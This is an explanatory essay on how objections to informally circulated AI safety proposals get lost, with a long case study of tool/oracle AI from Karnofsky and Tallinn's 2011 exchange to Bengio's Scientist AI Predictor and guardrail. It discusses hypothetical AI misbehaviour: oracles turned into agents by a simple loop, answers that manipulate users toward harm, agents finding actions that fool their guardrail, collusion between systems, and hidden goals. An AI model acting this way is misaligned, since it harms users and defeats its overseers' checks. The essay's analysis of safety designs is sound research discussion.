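# How Failure Modes Go Unexamined in Informally Circulated AI Safety Proposals

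## How AI safety proposals spread and how they are criticised

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many proposed solutions first appeared in conversations, blog posts or interviews, where no editor had asked anyone to look for flaws. Whether the flaws become known then depends on who hears the idea, who is free to object, and whether anyone has to reply.

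A household example helps to fix the vocabulary. A landlord wants tenants to survive a fire and decides to fit a battery-powered smoke alarm in every flat. That plan is a *proposal*. In AI safety, a proposal is a suggested way of building, training or governing AI so that it is safe, at any level of detail from a remark to a paper. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which someone could carry out the proposal as described and still not get the promised safety. Burnt toast sets the alarms off, tenants take out the batteries to stop the noise, and a flat with an alarm on its ceiling has no warning of a fire. (If the landlord never buys the alarms, something has failed, but not the proposal.)

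An *objection* is an argument that a proposal has a failure mode. If a landlord proposes installing smoke alarms, for example, a neighbour might object that people will remove the batteries. Objections can be wrong, and this one is wrong if the alarms have sealed batteries. A *counterexample* is a concrete, fully described situation in which the proposal fails. For example, a tenant burns toast on Monday, pulls out the battery, forgets about it, and sleeps through a heater fire on Thursday. Counterexamples are harder to dismiss than general worries because the landlord has to say which step could not happen.

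### The channels and their rules

Many proposals start in conversation between colleagues, at lunch or at a workshop. Anyone present can object, and a good objection may rule out a bad idea within a minute, far faster than a journal could. But no one has to answer the objection, and people outside the conversation don't hear about it, so the next person to have the same idea starts without it.

An author may also share a draft as an online document with a handful of people, who write their criticisms in the margin. These readers are often the best informed people the author knows, and their objections are at least in writing. But the author chooses the critics and doesn't have to reply to them, and the final version usually omits their comments, so its readers cannot tell which objections were raised.

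Much of the public discussion takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of peer-reviewed safety research, calls them central platforms for certain communities and lists leaving them out as one of its limitations. LessWrong is the more open of the two. Its moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, and readers then vote posts and comments up or down. Established users' votes count for more.

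The Alignment Forum is much more selective. Its 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of people who can post and comment without review at about 50 to 100. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify, and people usually become members only after several existing members are excited about their work. Anyone else can submit a text for review, and the forum promises a decision within three days. During that time, the text is already open to public comment on LessWrong.

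*Welcome and FAQ* explains that the two sites share a database and that every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so outsiders can always object there in public. But their comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if somebody there promotes them, so a researcher who reads only that site may miss an objection posted on LessWrong. According to the guide, the Alignment Forum gathered roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments in its first three years, or four to five comments a post. These figures don't show how many of the comments were objections or how many of those got a reply. Neither site requires authors to answer criticism, though ignoring a popular critical comment may make an author look bad.

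AI companies publish much of their safety work on their own blogs. Colleagues and company staff critique it before publication. Afterwards anyone can respond, but usually elsewhere, since these blogs seldom have a comment section. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a rare account of the internal review. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity, remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned the company's image, and few addressed whether the work was right. The former employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on something that will not get clearance.

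That account is one person's memory of one company. Another former OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. If the first account is even roughly accurate, company review is thorough and compulsory but mostly checks for something other than failure modes. It may even filter out discussion of them. A former researcher told Transformer that the bar at OpenAI was far lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

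Preprint servers such as arXiv host papers that have not been through peer review, the assessment by other experts that journals and conferences usually require. Some are reviewed later, and others never are. Moderators check whether a submission resembles a research paper, but they do not vouch for its argument. Critics can respond publicly, either in a published reply or elsewhere, but the author can ignore them.

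Talks and interviews reach the widest audience but leave the least room for criticism. An interviewer or a few audience members can object on the spot, but the speaker can dismiss the objection in a sentence. Critics who respond in writing afterwards do so on other sites, which the speaker may never visit. Someone who watches the recording a year later sees the proposal without those responses.

### Why researchers built this system

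Part of the explanation is historical. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the first organisation devoted to the subject, about 25 years ago. For most of the time since, academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, put it to Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The early safety community also distrusted academia. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post urging closer ties with universities, recalls that the community favoured independent centres because it thought academia was not ready for the task.

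The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018. In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. An online forum now seemed more promising to them because it could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

Forum comments are a weaker check on AI safety proposals than peer review. A journal editor assigns a paper to a few reviewers whose job is to find its faults, and the author has to address their points before the paper is published. Forum readers choose whether to comment, so a post that every qualified reader finds boring or confusing gets no informed criticism.

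The founders were right about speed, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear constantly. The delay feels worse to people who expect human-level AI soon. Somebody who believes it is two years away, Hilton said, may think there is no time for writing. Even after the wait, a paper does not always get a careful reading. Reviewing dense technical papers is hard and unpaid, and enough reviewers have handed the task to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, extended its ethics statement to condemn the practice.

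Researchers also have more confidence in people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on an applicant you already know than to vet a stranger from the internet. Altair was talking about hiring, but it is also easier to ask an acquaintance for comments. A reviewer assigned by a conference may not know the author, and may not know the subject either, because "alignment" now covers work with quite different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recommends that conferences split the field into subareas with separate pools of reviewers.

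In the post *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) describes urging safety researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They answered that this was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When Krueger pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write machine-learning papers. Krueger then suggested learning how or hiring help, but they replied that they were all too busy with other things and that nobody wanted to do it.

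Krueger calls this a stylised recounting of a few conversations, and it covers only people outside both universities and the big companies. The answer about already knowing everyone matters most for criticism. It is a fair answer if the purpose of publishing is to inform colleagues, but the people already working on an idea are the wrong audience, or at least an insufficient one, for finding out what is wrong with it.

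Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing makes a good moat, because people who want to enter the area have to come and talk to you, and you need not fear "somebody with more skills and experience coming along and trashing your work". One commenter objected that forum posts are free to read and easier than most papers, so if anything the moat is around the journals. Another thought it far more plausible that people find academic writing tedious and exaggerate its drawbacks. Krueger replied that the point was about incentives and did not accuse anyone of bad motives. The commenters have the stronger argument about public posts, but the moat is real for work that circulates only in conversation and shared drafts, whatever anyone's motives are.

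The more serious dispute was about whether formal publication is worth the time and effort. One commenter, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, thought that preparing conference papers could halve what some people otherwise get done. Neuroscientists had sometimes told this commenter that they might be the first person to read a paper in detail apart from its referees and the writers' close collaborators. Another commenter, who had moved to LessWrong from neuroscience, pointed out under *Publish or perish* that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas anybody can read the comments on a blog post. A third, who writes for both kinds of outlet, replied that publication is a public good whose benefits go mostly to other people, so individuals who weigh only their own time and effort will do too little of it. The same commenter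 suspected that much forum work "would be quickly demolished as duplicative of work you're unaware of" if it went to reviewers.

Both sides can be right because they have different kinds of flaw in mind. Forum regulars are good at catching the errors they know how to look for, usually within hours, but poor at catching those that only an outsider would notice.

### What peer review does cover

Some safety research does go through peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1 per cent of them at machine-learning and language-processing venues. A reader commenting on the article in Transformer said, without giving figures, that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference.

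Reviewers, however, are far more likely to see a technique for today's models, with a measured score, than a plan for keeping a much more capable system under control. Three topics make up 72 per cent of the papers in *Whose Safety?*: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; red-teaming, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses; and alignment training. Of all the papers, 93.8 per cent rely on automated measurements, and almost none address the catastrophic risks on which the field bases its public case.

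Publication does not guarantee outside checking either. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their own limitations in substance, but none cited a replication, audit or attack on its main result by anyone outside the team. The sample is tiny and Navaie alone did the coding. The statistical upper bound on the true rate of papers citing such checks is about 28 per cent. The test is also harsh, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of a result it is announcing for the first time. Outsiders can still audit or attack a result before publication, but none of the papers reported that this had happened.

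### A study of the community

The fullest academic description of the people behind the forums is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), which examines how the community sustains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. It argues that people drawn to three overlapping sets of ideas have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. These ideas are effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions; and the study of existential risk.

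The evidence comes from web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions, where Ahmed and colleagues found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate the path with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and keeps reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Members of the community have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so its claims reach well beyond the websites.

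If that picture is right, the people best placed to criticise a proposal will often have learned the subject where its author did, and may share the assumption that needs questioning. Personal ties could make criticism harder still. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, company staff and funders work in the same few buildings and are often friends or partners. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 (it is also Transformer's main funder). The article's sources mostly thought that people handle these ties in good faith. Even so, it is harder to put an objection in writing when the project is a friend's or a grantmaker's favourite than when it is a stranger's.

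The study by Ahmed and colleagues cannot show that this community handles objections worse than others do, because it describes only one group. It deliberately leaves out parallel groups, including the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on present-day harms. The limited comparative evidence suggests that both groups are insular. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* reports a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller in which safety papers and ethics papers both tended strongly to cite their own side. A claim is also not false just because it originated in a close-knit group.

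The study also reflects a point of view. For *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and the editors of the special journal issue that published the study. Ahmed, who is openly critical of the community, said that it now faced more critique but "no accountability". The editors said that contributors to the issue had reviewed one another's papers because earlier reviewers elsewhere had balked at the subject of power. One editor called the process supportive.

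### Four places to lose an objection

An objection can improve a proposal only after someone finds it, someone writes it down, it reaches the proposal's supporters, and they answer it. The process can stop before any of these steps.

A flaw may go unnoticed because the people who could spot it in an afternoon, such as a control engineer or an economist, do not read the Alignment Forum. The former OpenAI employee's account suggests that a flaw may also go unnoticed when a researcher expects difficulty getting clearance and never starts the project that would have exposed it.

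Objections most easily go unwritten when a proposal circulates through conversation and shared drafts. Several people may know why the idea fails, having worked it out themselves or heard it at a workshop, while a newcomer who searches for criticism finds none and assumes that others approve of the idea.

A published objection may not reach a proposal's supporters. It may appear under the LessWrong copy of a post, in a reply paper, or on a blog that the speaker in a popular interview has never heard of. Outsiders can't easily prove that supporters missed an objection, because people seldom say what they have read. The usable evidence is a reply, a citation or a change in the proposal. Without any of these, it is often impossible to tell whether supporters did not know of the objection or knew and carried on.

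Supporters can respond to an objection without abandoning their proposal. They can change it, argue that the objection is mistaken, or admit that they have no solution yet. Each response leaves later readers better informed, and an admission may be the most useful because other researchers can then see where work is needed. Readers lose out when supporters repeat the proposal as though nobody had objected.

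A proposal with an open objection may still be worth pursuing. A landlord who hears that some tenants take the batteries out of their smoke alarms should still fit the alarms, since most tenants will leave them alone and some of those will wake up in time. But the landlord should change what the tenants are promised, and perhaps which alarms to order next year. Research also often advances when people work on an idea with a known flaw until someone finds a fix. How much an open objection should count depends on what else could stop the failure from causing harm, so a flaw that is tolerable in one safeguard among several is much less tolerable in a proposal that its supporters offer as the whole solution. Navaie observes that a success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of AI, while in alignment the remaining 0.1 per cent could include an irreversible catastrophe.

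## AI that only answers questions: from tool AI in 2012 to Scientist AI in 2026

One of the oldest proposals in the field is to build an AI that answers questions and does nothing else. If it never sends an email, moves money or runs a machine, a person always decides whether to act on its advice. Researchers call such a system an oracle or a tool AI, and contrast it with an agent, which chooses actions to bring about goals. The best-known objection, almost as old as the proposal, is that turning a good enough oracle into an agent takes very little programming. Holden Karnofsky encountered this objection in 2011, and Yoshua Bengio did in 2023.

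### A program modelled on Google Maps

In May 2011 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute (now Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the institute's research was likely to be useful. He and Tallinn edited the transcript together and kept arguing by email for another month. GiveWell's website hosts the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

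Karnofsky's proposal was simple. If a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. On 18 May he wrote the idea out as a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
1  goal = interpret(the user's request)
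2  for each action in the list of possible actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      score = goal(outcome)
5      if this score beats the best so far, remember the action
6  report(the remembered action)
```

Suppose a mayor asks how to halve the number of road deaths. Line 1 turns the request into a scoring rule that gives futures with fewer deaths a higher score. Line 2 runs through the options, from lower speed limits to closing every road in town. Line 3 predicts each option's consequences from a fixed body of data, and line 4 scores the prediction. Line 5 keeps the best option found so far. Line 6 shows the mayor the best option and its predicted consequences, and then the program stops. The mayor can follow the advice, ignore it, or ask again with an extra condition, such as keeping the roads open.

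Karnofsky thought only line 3 needed anything beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function was supposed to be dangerous.

Tallinn picked the prediction function, and his questions showed that he was thinking of what somebody else might do with it. Five days before Karnofsky wrote the program, Tallinn had warned that an oracle leads to disaster once someone connects it to a trivial "master" program with a goal. In the program above, that means changing line 6 so that the computer carries out the action it has found and then returns to line 2, with the predictor left unchanged. Tallinn gave the example of a master program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. When he asked whether Karnofsky agreed that the extension was easy, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

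Karnofsky was not much troubled by this, because he was more worried about what the oracle's owner might do with it. An oracle that powerful would help its owner get whatever they wanted, so a greedy owner could use it to design superweapons and take over the world. Such a person would have no reason to let the machine act on its own and no interest in research on friendly AI. As for ordinary users, he thought that putting Google Maps in control of your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

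That has aged badly, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. So has one of his supporting arguments. Karnofsky doubted that a program could improve itself into a general intelligence, and pointed out that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, not from a program teaching itself from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules. (Karnofsky did say that this was possible in principle for chess, where a computer can simulate the whole environment, and his doubt about the real world was more reasonable.)

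Karnofsky gave no real answer to one of Tallinn's points. Tallinn proposed that anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle should ask what it does when given an extremely hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If powerful parts of the system work towards the answer, what stops them from causing harm along the way, for instance by taking over more computers? Karnofsky replied that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe, and moved on.

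### Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. One of his complaints was that almost no public material explained why advanced AI was likely to work only as an agent. He also tried to distinguish tools from oracles. He understood an oracle to be either a dangerous AI locked in a box or an AI carefully built to want to answer helpfully. A tool, in his account, has no desires. It scores the options and displays them, so he saw no reason to expect trickery. Several commenters thought there was no real difference between the two.

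Yudkowsky replied a month later that four components of Karnofsky's program were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work.

One of them was the search through possible actions. Google Maps does not check every route because there are far too many. Yudkowsky compared this to solving a Rubik's Cube, where predicting the result of any turn is easy, yet researchers took about thirty years to prove that 20 moves are always enough. Line 2 is therefore impossible as written. A real program has to take shortcuts, and its answer depends on them as well as on the user's goal.

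The cube also counted against Karnofsky's idea of copying the human method of prediction and running it on faster hardware. People found the 20-move solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new programs to exploit it, not by ordinary thinking. An oracle that beats humanity at such problems must be able to do original research and write its own code, which makes line 3 much more powerful than it looks.

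People may also be unable to check the AI's report. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, its users cannot check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. They have to take the answer on faith, which is what showing the plan to a human was meant to avoid.

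Rewarding answers that leave the user with accurate beliefs, the obvious remedy, can still go wrong. Yudkowsky used an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that nothing will help and that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, the disease is gone, and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring the outcome instead of the accuracy doesn't help either, because the highest score may then go to a false statement that leads the patient to do something useful. Yudkowsky concluded that "just make suggestions" is an English sentence rather than a design, and that the danger appears when someone tries to write it as mathematics.

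He also defended the institute's failure to discuss tool AI earlier. He wrote that everybody has an obvious solution, and they are all different. Ray Kurzweil's was merging humans with machines, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's was AI that values a certain kind of complexity in what it perceives. Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had each called the institute silly for ignoring some other answer, and the leading AI textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. He argued that the institute wasn't negligent for failing to refute this one idea, because nobody can refute them all in advance.

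This is a good argument about ideas that nobody has put to you, since suggesting a solution takes a sentence and showing what is wrong with it takes days. But Karnofsky had been putting this idea to the institute's people for at least a year. In 2011 he told Tallinn that they had repeatedly argued back, "but never in a way that has made sense to me". Their objection reached him in conversation, in a form that he could not use and nobody else could read. One LessWrong commenter admitted that the community had often raised the possibility of a powerful but limited AI and "often decided to skip the question because it's very hard to think about". The institute's people wrote their answer down only after a public attack from an outsider.

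In the comments, Karnofsky sketched how to make a tool out of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future sense data, and that its users would have no idea what its internal models refer to. Karnofsky thought that normal software development had often solved such problems with a good interface. By the end of the exchange, he found it plausible that general AI would need a substantially different approach from ordinary software, though he still wanted specifics.

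### Why agents might win anyway

Even a perfectly safe tool AI is little use if everyone prefers agents. Commenters raised this problem in 2012, citing stock trading, where programs that act within milliseconds had already pushed out human traders with clever advisers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed the point in a 2016 essay with two arguments. The first is that companies will switch to agents because they are faster and cheaper than tools that have to wait for a person to approve each step. The second is that a tool limited to the data its designers supply will learn more slowly and reason less well than an agent, which can choose what data to learn from, which experiments to run, how long to think and when to look something up. If that is right, people will build agents even when all they want is good answers.

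In 2016 Karnofsky listed the importance of AI risk among three matters on which he had changed his mind, and he later directed large grants towards work on it. But he did not renounce the general idea behind tool AI. His 2022 essay on reasons for hope about alignment still included AI systems with deliberately limited aims.

### Bengio's AI scientist

On 7 May 2023 Bengio published a blog post proposing "AI scientists". Such a system would build theories that explain the available observations and give only probabilistic answers to questions about them. People would set the goals, take the actions and bear the moral responsibility. Bengio thought this approach avoided the alignment problem altogether and suggested a policy of banning autonomous AI systems unless they were proven safe.

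LessWrong users noticed the resemblance within a day. The user who reposted the text wrote that its structure was very similar to the historical tool AI proposals, and named Gwern's essay as the best response. A commenter thought that Bengio was "where Holden was at 10 years ago" and hoped that similar arguments would persuade him. Another said the step from such a system to an agent was tiny, perhaps as easy as putting it inside something like AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop. In the most useful comment, a user asked what was supposed to make the AI safe. It might be safe because it has no means of acting, or because nothing in it drives towards harm. Bengio's post did not separate the two, but the difference matters because a master program of a few lines can supply the means of acting.

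Bengio and twelve co-authors set out a fuller plan, now called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The design keeps track of several competing explanations for the same data and gives more weight to simple ones that fit, to avoid confident mistakes. This time they addressed the known objections to oracles. In their summary of the paper, they conceded that bad actors could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continually feeding it the results. They treated this scenario, which is Tallinn's master program, as misuse that technical guardrails, security and law should prevent.

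They also proposed safeguards against an oracle that steers the world through its answers. The oracle could make each prediction for an imaginary world in which the AI does not exist, so that the prediction ignores its own influence. It would be trained on a fixed objective that does not depend on interaction with the world. That objective has a single best solution, which the system approaches as computing power grows, so the system would not be free to choose between answers.

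A commenter under the summary liked the direction but thought that none of this gave any assurance of safety. The commenter argued that the imaginary-world method fails if several AI systems collude, and that several models of the world may fit the data equally well but give different answers about everything else, so a very intelligent system could still pick the one it preferred. The commenter also disputed the distinction between agents and other systems, arguing that a program that rates chess moves is only a classifier until somebody labels its output "moves", which makes it a chess player.

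The person who replied did not defend the paper's arguments directly, saying that they represented Bengio's views. They argued instead that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes in the world, and the longer the period over which it measures them. A system trained on a company's share price over several years is at the riskier end of this scale, and a system scored directly on its outputs is at the safer end. This argument is better than one that draws a sharp line, because the chess example doesn't refute it, but it gives less assurance of safety.

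A later LessWrong critique shows how easily objections to a famous person's proposal can get lost. It mentions LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio announced in June 2025, so it dates from then or later, and it discusses only the 2025 design. The author wrote it for an application, then decided it might interest others. Its first objection is that an AI asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent. The author recalled reading Yudkowsky's decade-old posts on why tool AI fails, and wrote that the plan was not doable for reasons "I'm sure other AI safety people have tried telling him before".

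The author assumed that others had already raised the objection, but offered no evidence that anyone had, and nearly left it in an application form. One of the first commenters had written up something similar but decided not to cross-post it to LessWrong, so anyone who read only LessWrong would have missed it. The author's assumption did little harm in this case, because the 2025 paper already discussed the conversion into an agent.

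### How the Predictor is trained

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete version so far. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people would say. Before the Predictor is trained, software tags almost every sentence in its training data as something somebody said, with the source and date. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the tagged data records only that the website made the claim. The software uses a second tag, for facts, only on direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems.

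A companion system, the Explainer, then proposes explanations in plain language for why people said what they said. Whenever somebody has claimed something, one of the explanations must be that the claim is true, written in the format for facts. The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training improves those probabilities. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in history or psychology, where the data contain little except people's opinions. Users can later ask questions in the format for facts and get the Predictor's estimate of the truth instead of an imitation of a human answer.

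The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's starting probability by the probability of the data if that theory is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that a flat Earth and a round Earth start out equally probable, and that a measurement has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring on a flat Earth and a 99 per cent chance on a round one. After that measurement, the round Earth has a probability of 99.9 per cent. A thousand people saying that the Earth is flat would barely change this, since a shared false belief explains their statements well enough. The starting probabilities favour theories with short descriptions.

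Another rule, meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals, is that training may use only a fixed collection of past data and may never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens after people receive its answers. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Bengio explained that rewarding an oracle for making good predictions in future gives it a reason to make the world easier to predict, and that a world without people would be very easy to predict.

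Bengio said in the interview that earlier thinkers' mistake was to assume that this kind of reward was the only way to train an oracle. Tallinn did worry in 2011 about an oracle that maximises the chance of its answer being true. But his master program is a separate problem, because it works on any accurate predictor, regardless of how it was trained.

### What the theorem proves

Before the finished system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm becomes if the answer is released than if it is withheld. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the risk of the harm above a limit the designers chose.

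The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

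probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one in a billion equally accurate Predictors is dangerous (*R*), and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common (*C*), the risk is at most one in a million. The dangerous share in each band of equally accurate Predictors is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. The paper calls the result algebraic once the reader grants that *C* exists. It formally requires only that *C* be finite, so the bound is useful only if someone can also show that *C* × *R* is small. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly.

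The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of minus 20,000. The paper notes that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. However, most of the argument's persuasive force comes from this example, and independence is its weakest assumption. A network that has wrongly learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless will make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. An appendix acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that harmful Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the training error.

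The case for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Training is neutral in this sense if swapping futures that looked equally likely beforehand makes no difference to it. Neutrality rules out many hidden goals, but not all of them. In the paper's example, a number drifts up and down at random, partly in response to the published predictions. A neutral Predictor cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because swapping up and down would turn the target into −5. It can still steer towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged.

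Bengio made a stronger claim in the interview than the paper does. He said that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do, and asked what evil could come from such a network. A typical random network could do little harm because it knows nothing, but the theorem needs dangerous Predictors to be rare in every band, including those where the network predicts extremely well. Very few random networks predict that well, and it is much less obvious that dangerous ones are rare among them. The paper states this stronger requirement openly, but someone who had heard only the interview would not know about it.

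Several other conditions must hold. The ideal reasoner must be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use, since many individually acceptable answers could together cause a disaster. The tagging software must work, but the paper specifies only what it should do and gives no finished algorithm. Developers must also train the Predictor from scratch, because fine-tuning an existing language model forfeits the guarantee. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, and groups of Predictors that interact. It proposes searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. This test would refute the claim that *R* is small if it found many, but finding none would not establish the claim.

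### The objection becomes a feature

The theorem also does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, which are now part of the plan. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, had understood the main idea to be that Scientist AI was not an agent. Bengio said this was partly because of how he had explained it. LawZero plans to build the guardrail first, as a check on other companies' agents. It then wants to turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and choosing an action based on the answers.

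Wiblin remarked that people used to criticize the plan because it would be too easy to turn the oracle into an agent by asking whether an action would achieve a goal and picking whichever action raised the probability. He asked whether the idea now was to do basically that while keeping some of the safety, and Bengio replied, "Yes, exactly."

The agent keeps lines 1 to 5 of Karnofsky's program but acts at line 6, unless a guardrail vetoes the action. Bengio himself pointed out that the veto creates a new problem. A clever agent searching for high-scoring actions will tend to find ones that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. He thinks no guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial opponent. He proposes using one network as both the agent and the guardrail, and training it so that the agent avoids areas where the guardrail's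 predictions are uncertain. He said the same kind of mathematics covers this case, but the agent might take years rather than months.

In May 2023 the proposal was attractive because people would take all the actions. Three years later the same research programme leads to an AI that acts. The change has good reasons, since customers want agents and somebody will supply them. But anyone who supports Scientist AI because of the 2023 post is supporting something its inventor no longer considers sufficient.

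### Where the objections of 2011 and 2012 stand

Tallinn's test question now has an answer. When asked about an unsolved problem in mathematics, the Predictor runs its fixed network, possibly averages over some explanations, and returns a probability between 0 and 1. If it has too little computing power to settle the question, the probability stays away from 0 and 1. Its training never rewarded it for acquiring more computing power. The remaining worry is that a hidden goal might arise in the network anyway, which the theorem is meant to show is improbable.

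The 2026 design also deals fairly well with Viliam_Bur's patient. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an event with its own effects, and train the Predictor to forecast what would happen if a given answer were published. A forecast should still be correct after people have reacted to it. Sometimes several forecasts pass that test, as when a trusted AI could make either candidate win an election by predicting that candidate's victory. Ordinary software outside the network then chooses among them, under rules that people can inspect. In the patient's case, the guardrail would compare the risk of suicide after the bleak answer with the risk after silence, and withhold the answer, provided the Predictor foresees the patient's despair.

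There is some progress on the problem of reports that nobody can check. The Explainer has to state its reasons in sentences, each with a probability, so a user can look for the weak step. The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that the network might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words, a problem for which other researchers have held a prize contest. A biologist who reads "this protein will fold as predicted: 97 per cent" still has to take the claim on trust.

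In Scientist AI, the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about understanding what the user wants becomes a difficulty about describing the harm to avoid. Designers may write that description in ordinary language, and where it is ambiguous the Predictor is supposed to hedge, which makes the guardrail more likely to refuse. That seems adequate for a system that only answers questions. However, the Scientist AI proposal concedes that a definition of harm able to withstand an optimiser searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It claims not to need one because the Predictor doesn't optimise for anything in the world. The planned agent would do so, and it would also bring back the search through possible actions, which Yudkowsky called impossible as Karnofsky had written it.

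Nobody disputes Tallinn's main objection any more. Anyone who obtains the Predictor without its guardrail can turn it into an agent by adding a loop. Bengio now thinks that people using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than losing control of it, which is close to what Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011. He looks to treaties and shared control by governments for protection.

Gwern's objection is the hardest to settle by reasoning alone. The LessWrong critic's version, that a system cannot learn causes and effects without acting, goes too far, because an AI can learn from records of other people's experiments. Bengio plans to train on records of what other agents did and what followed. An AI that can choose its own experiments still has an advantage, which he proposes to recover by having the Predictor estimate which experiment would teach the most. He expects Scientist AI to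 be more capable than current models of the same size because it reasons more carefully about causes. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that AI companies would already be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that they probably did not understand it yet, and acknowledged that he had not published the mathematics.

He had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by then and was negotiating with governments for more. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If the honest models are clearly weaker, Gwern will have been right about capability, which matters most to the companies.

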